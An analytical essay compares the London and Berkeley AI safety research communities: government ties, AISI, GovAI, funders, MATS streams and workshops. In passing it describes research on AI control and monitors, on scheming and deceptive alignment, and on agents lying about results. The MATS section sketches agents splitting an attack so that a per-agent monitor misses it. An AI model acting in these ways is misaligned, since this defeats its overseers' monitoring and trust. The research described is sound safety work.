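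Dividing by head count matters because London's community has grown to about 1.6 times as many technical researchers as Berkeley's, on the 2026 counts. If 20 people in each city wrote conceptual work, they would make up 17% of Berkeley's researchers and 10% of London's. London would need 33 authors to match Berkeley's share. To see whether Berkeley also leads in influence, someone could identify the arguments that later researchers used to choose an experiment or write a policy, and trace each one to its source.

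## Governance and closeness to government

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, publicly traced a policy to the research behind it, which is usually hard to do. Liam Byrne, an MP on a parliamentary committee, had asked him about AI systems that advance faster than anyone can make them safe. Burnham answered by reading from a letter that had arrived from the AI Security Institute (AISI) the day before. Byrne recorded the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

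In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They thought, though they were very uncertain, that AI capabilities might improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

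Burnham used the occasion to call for an international agreement that keeps humans in control of AI. A research group in Berkeley would struggle to get such a quick response from its head of government, although METR's president spoke to a Senate subcommittee two months earlier.

The episode fits an obvious explanation, that London's research agenda differs from Berkeley's because a national government is nearby. By head count, Berkeley has very little governance work, while London has between the field's average share and twice that. Closeness to government might explain this gap, and perhaps also why London has many evaluators.

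### AISI inside the government

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department of Science, Innovation, and Technology. That department has apparently become part of a larger one, because the minister for AI now speaks for a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as in Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). AISI says it does research "to enable advanced AI governance", so even its technical work is meant to serve governance.

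Some of AISI's leaders have also advised prime ministers. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes Henry de Zoete, now an AISI director, as a former adviser to the prime minister on AI. It lists Jade Leung as both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser in November 2025.

AISI's budget is harder to determine than its connections. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions £500 million of new money, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. But the new money must also fund cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement gives no separate figure for AISI. Bloomberg calls AISI the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, which is plausible given its technical staff of more than 100.

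AISI has money, staff and influential contacts, but no legal powers over AI companies. It can't make a company hand over a model, and the companies that have let it test models before release did so voluntarily. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined this arrangement in November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but stresses that AISI is not a regulator. If AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, the company doesn't have to act on AISI's view.

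The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Among other things, the government can't require access to models, make companies report incidents, or restrict or halt a model's deployment. New laws might not fully solve the problem, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction.

### The White House and the unreleased models

The weakness of voluntary access became obvious in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but not to AISI. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

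Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to make sure American systems were secure before other countries saw the models. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

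On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, confirmed the next day that AISI would continue to test models before release. He was "very confident" about access to the latest models but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

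Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days between the first report and the restoration of access. AISI could presumably test the models after their public release, like any other customer, so it mainly lost time. That time matters a lot because a company can fix a dangerous flaw or delay the launch if testers find the flaw before release, but once the model is public, anyone can try to exploit it.

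The dispute complicates the idea that London's evaluators benefit from having a government nearby, because the US government can take away access that the British government helps AISI get. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and the reported White House request was about sharing models with foreign partners. For about two weeks, METR may therefore have had better access to the newest American models than the British state did. But the Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and a private evaluator in London would have had no minister to lobby for it.

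Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, and to do more research on subjects such as how one country could verify what another is doing with AI. They don't want it to become a research funder, although it already funds research through its Alignment Project. If AISI took their advice, London's work would shift somewhat from testing models toward governance and the technology needed for it.

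### From an official's question to a research agenda

A nearby government can shape research only if its officials need an answer they can't work out themselves, such as whether AI makes bioterrorism more likely. A public body then has to hire researchers to test what AI models know about biology. Their results have to raise further questions that other groups in the city take up, because those groups know the people involved and can see that someone in government wants the answers.

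GovAI provides an example of the last step. A model's score on a biology test isn't a probability of attack, so an official can't do much with it directly. In December 2025, GovAI's Luca Righetti published a method for converting such results into estimates of risk. Suppose that AI raised the proportion of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks. Righetti estimated that the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Together, these figures imply an average death toll per epidemic of

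12,000 ÷ (0.01 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million

Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and reached similar central estimates, though all of them were very uncertain.

This is the kind of question a government would want answered, and it builds on evaluations. But Righetti's stated starting point was the testing that AI companies do, not AISI's. The same report could have been written in Berkeley, where METR also reads what companies publish about their models' dangers.

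Geoffrey Irving's account of working at AISI is better evidence about the earlier steps. Irving, who joined from Google DeepMind and became AISI's chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that research there "translates unusually directly into policy and action". Within days of arriving, he was checking the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of promises AI companies made at a 2024 summit, for technical accuracy. More recently, AISI's results on Anthropic's Mythos models got a lot of attention in the British government and abroad.

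Research does reach officials, but it's less clear that they decide what it is about. Although AISI had a government's reasons for hiring Irving, a good part of the agenda came from him. In his earlier post, Irving recalled that while considering the job, he asked what he would work on, given that AISI already had people doing evaluations. One reply was "What do you think?", so he wrote a long list on the whiteboard. He ended up working on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

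AI control followed a similar path. When AISI began to study it, no developer had any control measures in place, so there was nothing for a government to inspect. One team of researchers invented defences and another tried to beat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this general kind. Irving contrasts control with safeguards against biological misuse, where developers broadly agree on the threat and have working defences, so AISI can concentrate on breaking them. AISI's research looks less like a service to officials with an immediate question when the risk is further in the future.

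Irving thinks some of AISI's work is good because it happens inside the British government, and some because AISI is "an independent research org full of talented people". He used to believe that most worthwhile safety research belonged inside AI companies, and now calls that "a bad take". He thinks company safety teams tend to choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of culture and groupthink, and that outside organisations can try the others. This reasoning supports independence from companies, and would apply just as well to a non-profit in Berkeley.

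Irving's memories are limited evidence on their own, especially as he was encouraging readers to apply for his job. He also says that much of AISI's influence happens behind the scenes, where nobody else can check it. Ministers seem to have some say over the institute's emphasis, since replacing "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025 was presumably not the researchers' idea. But answering officials' questions is only part of what AISI does.

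Irving was about to leave AISI when he wrote this. He was moving back to the Bay Area for family reasons and planned to start a non-profit there for alignment research, while continuing to advise AISI. By the end of his time at AISI, he already specialised in alignment research, and most of the rest of his job was advising other teams, so the move can't have caused his focus on alignment. Someone counting researchers by city would still record a London evaluations body losing a person and Bay Area alignment gaining one.

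### GovAI's move to London

GovAI started about ten years ago and had its British office in Oxford until April 2025, when it moved to King's Cross in central London. Cavanaugh and Camilleri include it in the "organic ecosystem" that they say has emerged around AISI and the Bletchley summit. GovAI is older than AISI, so it can't owe its existence to AISI, but AISI may be part of the reason it moved to London. GovAI says the move made it easier to work with the people it wants to influence, and that it hopes to become a "central node" in AI governance.

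Former GovAI scholars and fellows have taken jobs at AISI, and GovAI has lent staff to the science ministry. When GovAI held an event in November 2025 to mark two years since Bletchley, the speakers included Narayan, AISI's Leung and Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. An institute in central London can host a minister and a DeepMind scientist at its office on the same day without either leaving the city. That would have been harder in Oxford and much harder in Berkeley.

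The move also means that London's lean toward governance is partly new. GovAI, which grew from around 30 staff to 40 during 2025, contributes more to it than any other organisation. Without GovAI, London would have less non-technical work than the field's average.

Much of GovAI's work is for governments outside Britain and for AI companies, and its research is less focused on Britain than one might expect if the British government shaped its agenda. GovAI's annual report describes six main lines of research, of which one is about US policy and none is specifically about British policy. Its researchers have worked out whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the US, and how the US Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs. One of them was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models.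 GovAI also works on Britain, and its long report on the country's approach to AI regulation proposed a flexible regulator for advanced AI.

Closeness to government seems to explain GovAI's location better than its research topics. The institute wanted to be near officials, companies and other researchers, and London has all three. Its topics depend more on which governments and companies have the most influence over AI, and many of those are American.

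### A capital compared with a university town

Comparing the amount of governance work in London and Berkeley has a serious flaw. London is both Britain's capital and the centre of its technology industry, whereas the US government is in Washington and most of the country's leading AI companies are across the country in the Bay Area. Americans who want to work on AI policy have an obvious reason to live in Washington. Berkeley may therefore have a small share of governance work only because it isn't a capital, not because American safety researchers care less about policy.

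GovAI runs three-month fellowships for people starting out in AI governance. In 2025 it hosted two groups of fellows in London, one from January and one from July, and in October it launched its first American group in Washington. GovAI had just moved from a university town to London, and it apparently preferred the capital to a university town in America too. It planned no group in Berkeley for 2025 or 2026. For 2026 it planned a larger Washington group, to run at the same time as the summer group in Britain, and expected about 100 fellows across the two countries.

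It would be fairer to compare London with Berkeley and Washington together. McAleese's count doesn't record cities, but it is possible to calculate how many people Washington would need. Berkeley has 14 non-technical people out of 139 on the strict lists, while London has 110 out of 230. If Washington has x non-technical people and no technical ones, the American pair matches London's share when

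(14 + x) ÷ (139 + x) = 110 ÷ 230

which gives an x of about 101. The count has 365 non-technical people who are in neither London nor Berkeley. If 28% of them work in Washington, the difference between the countries disappears. That seems quite plausible for the capital of the country that makes most of the leading models.

The difference between the two cities is real despite this objection, since someone who moves to London to work on AI policy will still find more colleagues nearby than someone who moves to Berkeley. But the objection undermines the idea that the difference comes from the outlook of the two research communities.

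If policy researchers gather near the government in both countries, then being close to it probably does attract them. But evaluators don't need a government nearby, since METR became one of the best-known in the world from an office thousands of kilometres from the White House. AISI does its testing in London because the British government decided to pay for it. Without that decision, London might not have had many evaluators, even though the government is there.

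### An off switch for AI

Berkeley has less governance work than London, but it isn't negligible. The clearest example is MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which Lisa Thiergart founded in February 2024, a few months before MIRI closed its agent foundations team. Thiergart is no longer research lead, and MIRI lists three current researchers. Aaron Scher studies how countries could check that others are keeping an agreement on AI. David Abecassis works on strategies for dealing with the dangers of frontier research. Peter Barnett, who studies the uses and limits of evaluations in regulation, joined MIRI in 2022 to do technical alignment research and moved to governance as the organisation changed direction.

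The team's research agenda describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the one MIRI prefers, countries first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They later use it to halt frontier development until researchers can justify confidence that it is safe to resume. MIRI thinks this could take decades.

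The other three scenarios are a US national project to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide, a continuation of today's light regulation, and a standoff in which countries hold back because rivals threaten to sabotage their AI projects. MIRI's researchers rated each scenario on four dangers, including "bad lock-in", in which a harmful arrangement becomes very hard to reverse.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
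|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

MIRI thinks even people who don't share its fears about misaligned AI should agree that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it decides to. It argues that building an off switch doesn't commit anyone to using it, and that the same ability to monitor AI projects and enforce limits on them would help against terrorism and international instability.

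Some people would probably dispute even that. A system that could detect and shut down AI projects anywhere in the world would be very powerful, and whoever ran it could misuse it. MIRI's rating of "medium" for bad lock-in may reflect this worry. MIRI also chose the ratings itself, and they seem to describe a halt that works. It acknowledges that a halt would be difficult to achieve, would delay the benefits of AI and isn't a complete strategy. A failed attempt might lead to one of the scenarios in the other three rows.

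The AI Futures Project is a less clear-cut example. It published *AI 2027*, which is a forecast rather than a proposal for a law or treaty, so it doesn't fit the usual definition of governance research very well. But Burnham's remarks to MPs were largely about the possibility that the forecast describes, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. People in government evidently need forecasts as well as proposals, and some of those forecasts come from Berkeley.

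### Whether the cities want different policies

Governance work in the two cities can differ in its recommendations as well as its amount. MIRI, in Berkeley, wants the world to prepare for a halt in AI development, while most of the London work described so far is about how to make companies develop AI more safely, on the assumption that they will continue. GovAI's researchers advise companies on their safety frameworks, which are written rules about which risks are unacceptable and how to avoid them. They have also studied how outside reviewers could check that companies follow these rules, and criticised the practice of relaxing protections because a competitor has released something just as dangerous.

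Burnham's proposals are similar in spirit. His four principles for an international agreement are that people can control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, that developers are open about risks, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public good. None of these principles would require a company to stop work on its next model.

Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone can make highly capable AI safe while companies are building it. If so, better tests, reporting and supervision might be enough. MIRI believes nobody can, in which case those measures would help companies document a disaster but not prevent it. AISI's letter expresses doubt that present techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, which is closer to MIRI's view than one might expect from a government body. But AISI is a directorate of a ministry, so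 it isn't in a good position to campaign for a worldwide halt that its ministers haven't endorsed. This may partly explain why its recommendations differ from MIRI's.

The policies don't divide neatly by city, either. ControlAI, which is in London, campaigns against the development of superintelligence, a position that might seem more typical of Berkeley. It has about ten people, more than MIRI's governance team. The Commons committee wants the British government to have the power to block a model's release, though blocking one model in one country is far weaker than a global halt on development. In Berkeley, METR reviews companies' own risk reports, which is very close to the outside checking that GovAI studies and that Burnham wants.

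Berkeley has so few people in governance that one organisation's opinions can be mistaken for the whole city's. Researchers in both cities write for some of the same readers. MIRI addresses its agenda to the US national security community, and GovAI plans to make more of its research relevant to American policymakers. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If the standards include the monitoring that an off switch would need, MIRI and the British government will have at least one policy in common, even if they disagree about whether to use the switch.

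## Employers, funders and training programmes as causes

Being close to a government helps explain why policy researchers live in London. It doesn't explain why METR tests models in Berkeley, or why Google DeepMind studies interpretability in London. There are three other plausible causes. A few large employers might decide what each city works on, or funders might, or each city might have a research culture that newcomers pick up. These explanations make different predictions:

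1. If employers are the cause, a city's lean should vanish when we leave out one large employer.
2. If funders are the cause, cities with the same funders should look alike.
3. If local culture is the cause, one organisation should do different work in each city.

### Researchers who change employer

The head count supports the employer explanation, because London's share of evaluators falls almost to Berkeley's when AISI is excluded. Berkeley's lean toward control similarly depends on Redwood, and much of London's lean toward governance depends on GovAI.

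But a city's lean towards one kind of work would usually shrink if its biggest employer were left out of the count, even if culture had caused the lean. Suppose London had always attracted people who like testing models, and the government set up AISI there to hire them. Leaving AISI out would give exactly the same numbers as if AISI had caused the lean.

Arthur Conmy apparently kept the same research agenda after changing employers. Conmy mentors fellows in London on judging interpretability techniques by how well they solve safety problems. One version of MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page places Conmy at Google DeepMind, on Nanda's team, and another places Conmy at Anthropic. Both list the same research directions in the same words, including work on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular fault so that researchers can study it. This is only one person, but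 it suggests that employers affect a city's research mainly by choosing whom to hire, and have less influence on what an established researcher wants to do.

Newcomers have less freedom to choose what they work on. According to MATS, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organisations pitched projects to fellows in one large stream of its summer 2026 programme. Fellows had about a week to try some out before submitting their preferences. One Google DeepMind mentor offers a choice of about five projects, and Redwood assigns projects by default, though MATS says both are open to other ideas. Employers can therefore influence what newcomers work on before hiring any of them.

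Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded in London in 2026, and OpenAI has said it wants the city to be its largest research centre outside the United States. Conmy's job shows that Anthropic does some safety research in London. But Anthropic's MATS stream, which covers control, scalable oversight and model internals, runs in the Bay Area, where MATS lists Ethan Perez as a mentor.

Removing London's lean toward evaluations would take a lot of hiring. In the 2026 counts, 135 of London's 196 technical safety researchers (69%) work at evaluation organisations. If the two companies added only people who work on other subjects, it would take 74 hires to reduce the evaluators' share to half and about 450 to reduce it to Berkeley's 21%.

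AISI announced a San Francisco office in 2024, but it doesn't seem to have become a second research centre, since AISI still advertises research jobs in London and its MATS mentor works there too. The office is therefore probably not a good test of whether an employer does the same work in both places. Apollo may be a better test within a year or two, once its new San Francisco office has published enough to compare with the London one.

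### Private grants and British public money

Many non-profits in the two cities depend on the same private donors. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave Redwood more than $20 million between 2021 and 2023 and CHAI about $11 million in 2021. In London, it helped start Apollo in 2023 with about $1.5 million and has supported GovAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has supported MIRI and Lightcone in Berkeley and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. LISA received a £1,268,000 grant in 2025.

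If private funders determined what researchers work on, these shared donors should make the work in the two cities similar. It is somewhat similar, since Redwood studies control and Apollo studies scheming, which are closely related subjects. But the same donor also funds a large governance institute in London and no equivalent in Berkeley. A funder might support whoever applies with a good plan, in which case the differences between its grantees come from the applicants.

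METR is a partial exception to the shared funding. Its largest known grant, about $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme connected with the conference organisation TED. This makes it harder to argue that both cities have evaluation groups because one funder was keen on evaluations.

Private money explains the divisions inside Berkeley better, since many of the organisations around Constellation could rely on Open Philanthropy but Lightcone couldn't. Even there, money doesn't explain everything, because MIRI closed its agent foundations team out of pessimism about the research.

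The British government is the one major funder that has clearly favoured London. It funds AISI, most of the £27 million Alignment Project, and ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. LISA's grant is about 5% of the Alignment Project's total. Berkeley has no public funder of safety research on this scale.

The UK government gave London a large group of people who test models by hiring researchers at AISI. Much of its grant money, however, went to mathematicians and other theorists elsewhere. Whether funding creates jobs in a city therefore seems to matter more to the research done there than who provides the money.

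The comparison suggests that funding affects work in London mostly through one employer, AISI, and that government funding and employment at AISI are therefore largely the same explanation. The comparison is imperfect, because the government needed its own staff to test unreleased models, which companies won't share widely, while the grants were always meant to bring in outside experts.

### MATS in two cities

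MATS is the closest thing to a test of local culture, because it runs one programme with one application process in both Berkeley and London. Its summer 2026 programme was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. An autumn programme ran from 28 September to 4 December. Most fellows in both programmes were in Berkeley.

MATS divides its work into tracks, such as theory or policy, and each track into streams led by one or more mentors. One MATS listing gives a city for 16 streams: eight in the San Francisco Bay Area, six in London and two in Washington. London's six include a theory stream and a biosecurity stream, but no policy and governance stream.

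Other pages describe some of the 2026 streams in more detail. The table sorts those whose mentors or organisations have a clear location.

| Track | London | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Apollo: how scheming could emerge | Anthropic: control, oversight and model internals |
| | AISI: control and groups of AI agents | Redwood: control |
| | Google DeepMind: control and tests for scheming | |
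| | Conmy: interpretability | |
| Theory | Calculating what networks do without running them | ARC: the same subject |
| Policy and governance | None | Google DeepMind: loss of control |
| | | A mentor at Constellation: dangerous capabilities |
| Strategy and forecasting | None | AI Futures Project: scenarios of AI development |

Control is the most common subject in both columns. The AISI stream is also largely about control, though one might expect it to measure dangerous capabilities. According to MATS's *Jacob Merizian* page, Merizian wants fellows to study whether one agent could plan an attack inside an AI company and give parts of it to other agents. A monitor that looks at one agent at a time might find nothing wrong, because each step could be harmless on its own. Fellows could also study whether agents become more willing to misbehave in a group.

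The governance row is the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true. MATS's *Policy and Governance* track includes a mentor at Constellation in Berkeley and another in Washington who works on how countries could verify compliance with AI agreements. MATS's *Fynn Heide, Saad Siddiqui, Isabella Duan* page also lists Bay Area staff of the Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation.

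London has a fair amount of governance work, and people who want to train in the subject there can apply for GovAI's fellowship. In summer 2026, fellows on its applied track worked on projects from AISI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and FAR.AI, among others, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. MATS therefore misses much of London's governance training, because another employer already provides it. FAR.AI is a Berkeley organisation, so some fellows in Britain work on questions that come from Berkeley.

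The MATS theory stream in London accepts only fellows who can work there in person. It covers the kind of calculation that ARC does and "no-coincidence principles". The idea is roughly that if a mathematical object has a property that looks very unlikely, there should be an explanation for it. For example, if a network with apparently random weights never gave a particular output, something in its structure should explain why. Researchers at ARC in Berkeley developed much of this agenda, so London now has a training stream in some of Berkeley's most distinctive mathematics.

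Agent foundations is a small part of the MATS theory track, whose autumn page describes eight streams. One is Demski's, and another looks for a better theory of how agents model, threaten or merge with each other. Others cover theories of how neural networks learn, the moral status of AI systems, and ways for an AI to prove its answers are correct. Mentors of one stream want to make AI models better at conceptual reasoning. That gives conceptual work an experimental side and makes it harder to separate from the work the claim assigns to London.

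### Why the comparison isn't an experiment

Fellows' own preferences help determine which city they work in. MATS says those who choose London typically want to be near a mentor or would rather work in Britain than the US. Applicants to the empirical track also rank the streams they want before mentors make their choices. Someone who already cares about scheming might therefore apply to Apollo and move to London to work there. A survey of London fellows would then find an interest in scheming that London didn't cause.

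Visas affect the choice too. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, an advert for the programme, offers London as a fallback for people who can't get an American visa. But MATS provides visas only for the US, so the fallback mainly helps people who can come to Britain without its help. Fellows on an American visa must also work full time, while exceptional fellows with other commitments may be able to work part time from Britain. The people in the two offices could easily differ in nationality, family circumstances and career stage before the city has affected them.

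MATS's selection process could also hide a real difference between the two cities. In a comment on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, someone who works in AI policy argued that a cohort's research interests are "a function of the program and its selection process". If MATS mostly admits people who want to run machine-learning experiments, most people in both offices will want to do that, even if the surrounding communities differ.

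MATS could run an experiment to test whether location affects what fellows work on. Some mentors need fellows in a particular city, but MATS records Merizian as having no preference between London and Berkeley. MATS could randomly assign fellows who also have no preference to one of the two cities, then check a year later what each of them works on.

The difficulty is the number of people. Suppose MATS assigned 20 fellows to each city, and that living in London really led 60% of them to work on evaluations, compared with 30% in Berkeley. The standard error of the difference would be

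√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20) = 0.15

The true difference of 30 percentage points is only twice the standard error, so the experiment would fail to detect it about half the time. MATS would have to combine several cohorts to learn much about a smaller difference.

### Google DeepMind in London and California

Most MATS streams belong to a particular employer, so a difference between the programme's London and Berkeley offices could come from the employers rather than the cities. Comparing Google DeepMind's safety staff in the two places avoids this problem because they share an employer.

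Fellows in Victoria Krakovna's stream must work in London, according to MATS's *Victoria Krakovna* page. Their work includes "conceptual research on deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well in training to protect a different goal, and designing honeypots, which are situations that tempt a model to misbehave when nobody seems to be watching. The wider Google DeepMind stream, also in London, offers projects on why agents lie about their results and how training affects whether people can follow a model's written reasoning.

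According to MATS's *Pegah Maham* page, Maham works for Google DeepMind in the Bay Area and supervises policy research on loss of control, which starts with careful descriptions of the threats and how they might develop. Google DeepMind thus has a conceptual researcher in London and a policy researcher near Berkeley. If each city's culture determined what its researchers study, as the claim suggests, we would expect the policy researcher to be in London and the conceptual researcher to be near Berkeley.

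Alex Turner fits the claim better. Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, was on Google DeepMind's scalable alignment team in the Bay Area as of November 2023. Turner is known for shard theory, the idea that training gives an agent many drives, each active in certain situations, rather than a single overall goal. A MATS stream on shard theory invites theory-minded fellows to help state it mathematically. But the stream has also produced practical techniques, such as steering vectors, which change a model's activations. Anthropic made a change of this kind to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

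These are only a few people, too few to show that Google DeepMind does the same mixture of work in both places. They are evidence against a strong version of the culture explanation, because a determined conceptual researcher can work in London. Culture could still have a weaker effect, for example on which projects a newcomer finds exciting.

Newcomers also carry ideas between the cities. The founders of MATS, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, also co-founded LISA. Many MATS fellows do extra months of funded research after the main programme, and LISA has housed fellows during that time. Alexander Meinke, now Apollo's head of research, began working on AI safety in a MATS cohort in 2023 with Owain Evans, whose group Truthful AI is in Berkeley. Meinke's colleague Teun van der Weij was in the next cohort.

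The work they now supervise starts from an argument that would be familiar in Berkeley. According to MATS's *Apollo Research Science of Scheming* page, AI might automate much of AI research before anyone builds a superintelligence. If the automated researcher schemes, its successors might too. Training may not prevent this, since people can reward only behaviour that looks good, and a capable model could learn to satisfy the supervisor instead of learning what the training was meant to teach. Apollo wants to measure how much models already try to satisfy the supervisor in this way and whether the problem gets worse as they grow.

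### LISA's case for London

The founders of LISA had to persuade researchers and donors that London was a good place for a new safety centre. Fox and colleagues argued that it was the only city outside the Bay Area with offices of all the major AI labs. Many capable people in London wanted to work on safety but couldn't or wouldn't move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture. The British government took AI safety seriously, and policymakers and researchers were within half an hour of each other. Visitors from Europe and America could also reach London easily.

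None of these reasons is specific to a research subject, since visas and families would keep a mathematician in London just as often as an evaluator. If people chose the city mainly for these reasons, it should have a fairly typical mix of safety research, with perhaps some extra governance work because policymakers are nearby. The very large share of evaluators needs another explanation, and AISI is the obvious one.

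Fox and colleagues wanted a wide range of agendas partly because they thought the most useful ones might not exist yet. They expected that if they diversified enough, some of the ideas at LISA would fail.

LISA's early tenants did only moderately varied work. Apollo tested models, Leap Labs worked on interpretability and BlueDot ran courses. LASR Labs, a London programme that puts newcomers in small teams to write a research paper, has also worked on familiar subjects. One of its best-known papers, *A is for Absorption*, showed that sparse autoencoders can miss a concept in some of the places where it occurs. AISI's Joseph Bloom co-wrote it.

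The people who pass through the LISA office are more varied than the organisations with permanent desks there. Iliad has taught agent foundations at the office, and fellows on the London theory stream can work from it. Early residents included independent researchers and people affiliated with the forecasting site Metaculus and the Montreal institute Mila.

LISA's admissions process may make its tenants less varied than Fox and colleagues would like. It relies on an advisory board drawn from member organisations, and the board included the heads of Apollo and Leap Labs. The board looked mainly for a record of good safety research or a convincing reference. This is a sensible way to avoid bad research, but it favours people whose work the existing tenants can judge. Someone with a strange new idea and no record would have found it harder to get in, even though Fox and colleagues particularly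 hoped to find new agendas.

Office fees could have a similar effect. LISA charges long-term residents, although it varies the price and invites people who can't afford it to get in touch. An evaluation company with clients can pay more easily than an independent theorist living on savings.

### FAR.AI's workshops

FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops also allow a comparison with the same organiser. Its *London Alignment Workshop 2026* had 34 speakers, of whom 13 (38%) worked at Google DeepMind (eight), AISI (four) or Apollo (one).

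At least six of the 15 longer talks were about governance or safety standards. Two speakers from the EU AI Office described how the rules for the most capable models work in practice. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University proposed that independent organisations check AI systems, with support from existing arrangements such as insurance and legal liability. FAR.AI's own Adam Gleave argued that companies and governments can't hold each other accountable without an agreed definition of a safe system.

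Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University discussed a theoretical approach to stopping models from recognising safety tests, using game theory about agents that can't remember enough to tell two situations apart. A model that can't distinguish a test from real use can't follow a different policy in each.

Two of the London speakers, who both work for organisations based there, disagreed about the methods of scheming research, one of London's main subjects. Christopher Summerfield, who works at both Oxford and AISI, warned that these methods may be circular and compared the research to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo spoke in favour of studying how scheming changes with scale.

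FAR.AI's Bay Area workshop, held in Santa Cruz in October 2024, covered many of the same topics, with sessions on threat models, monitoring, governance, interpretability, robustness and oversight. The speakers included Beth Barnes of METR and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood. The two events differed mainly in who came and how much attention European regulation received. Agent foundations wasn't a major subject at either event.

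The similarity is weaker evidence than it might seem, because organisers choose the speakers. Gleave was on the *London Alignment Workshop* programme committee, and only one of its four members, Krakovna, works for a London employer. The two events were also 17 months apart, and the EU's rules became much more concrete in between, so FAR.AI may have found more to discuss about them in 2026 wherever it held the workshop. It chose Washington, rather than London or Berkeley, for an event later that month specifically on technical ideas for AI policy.
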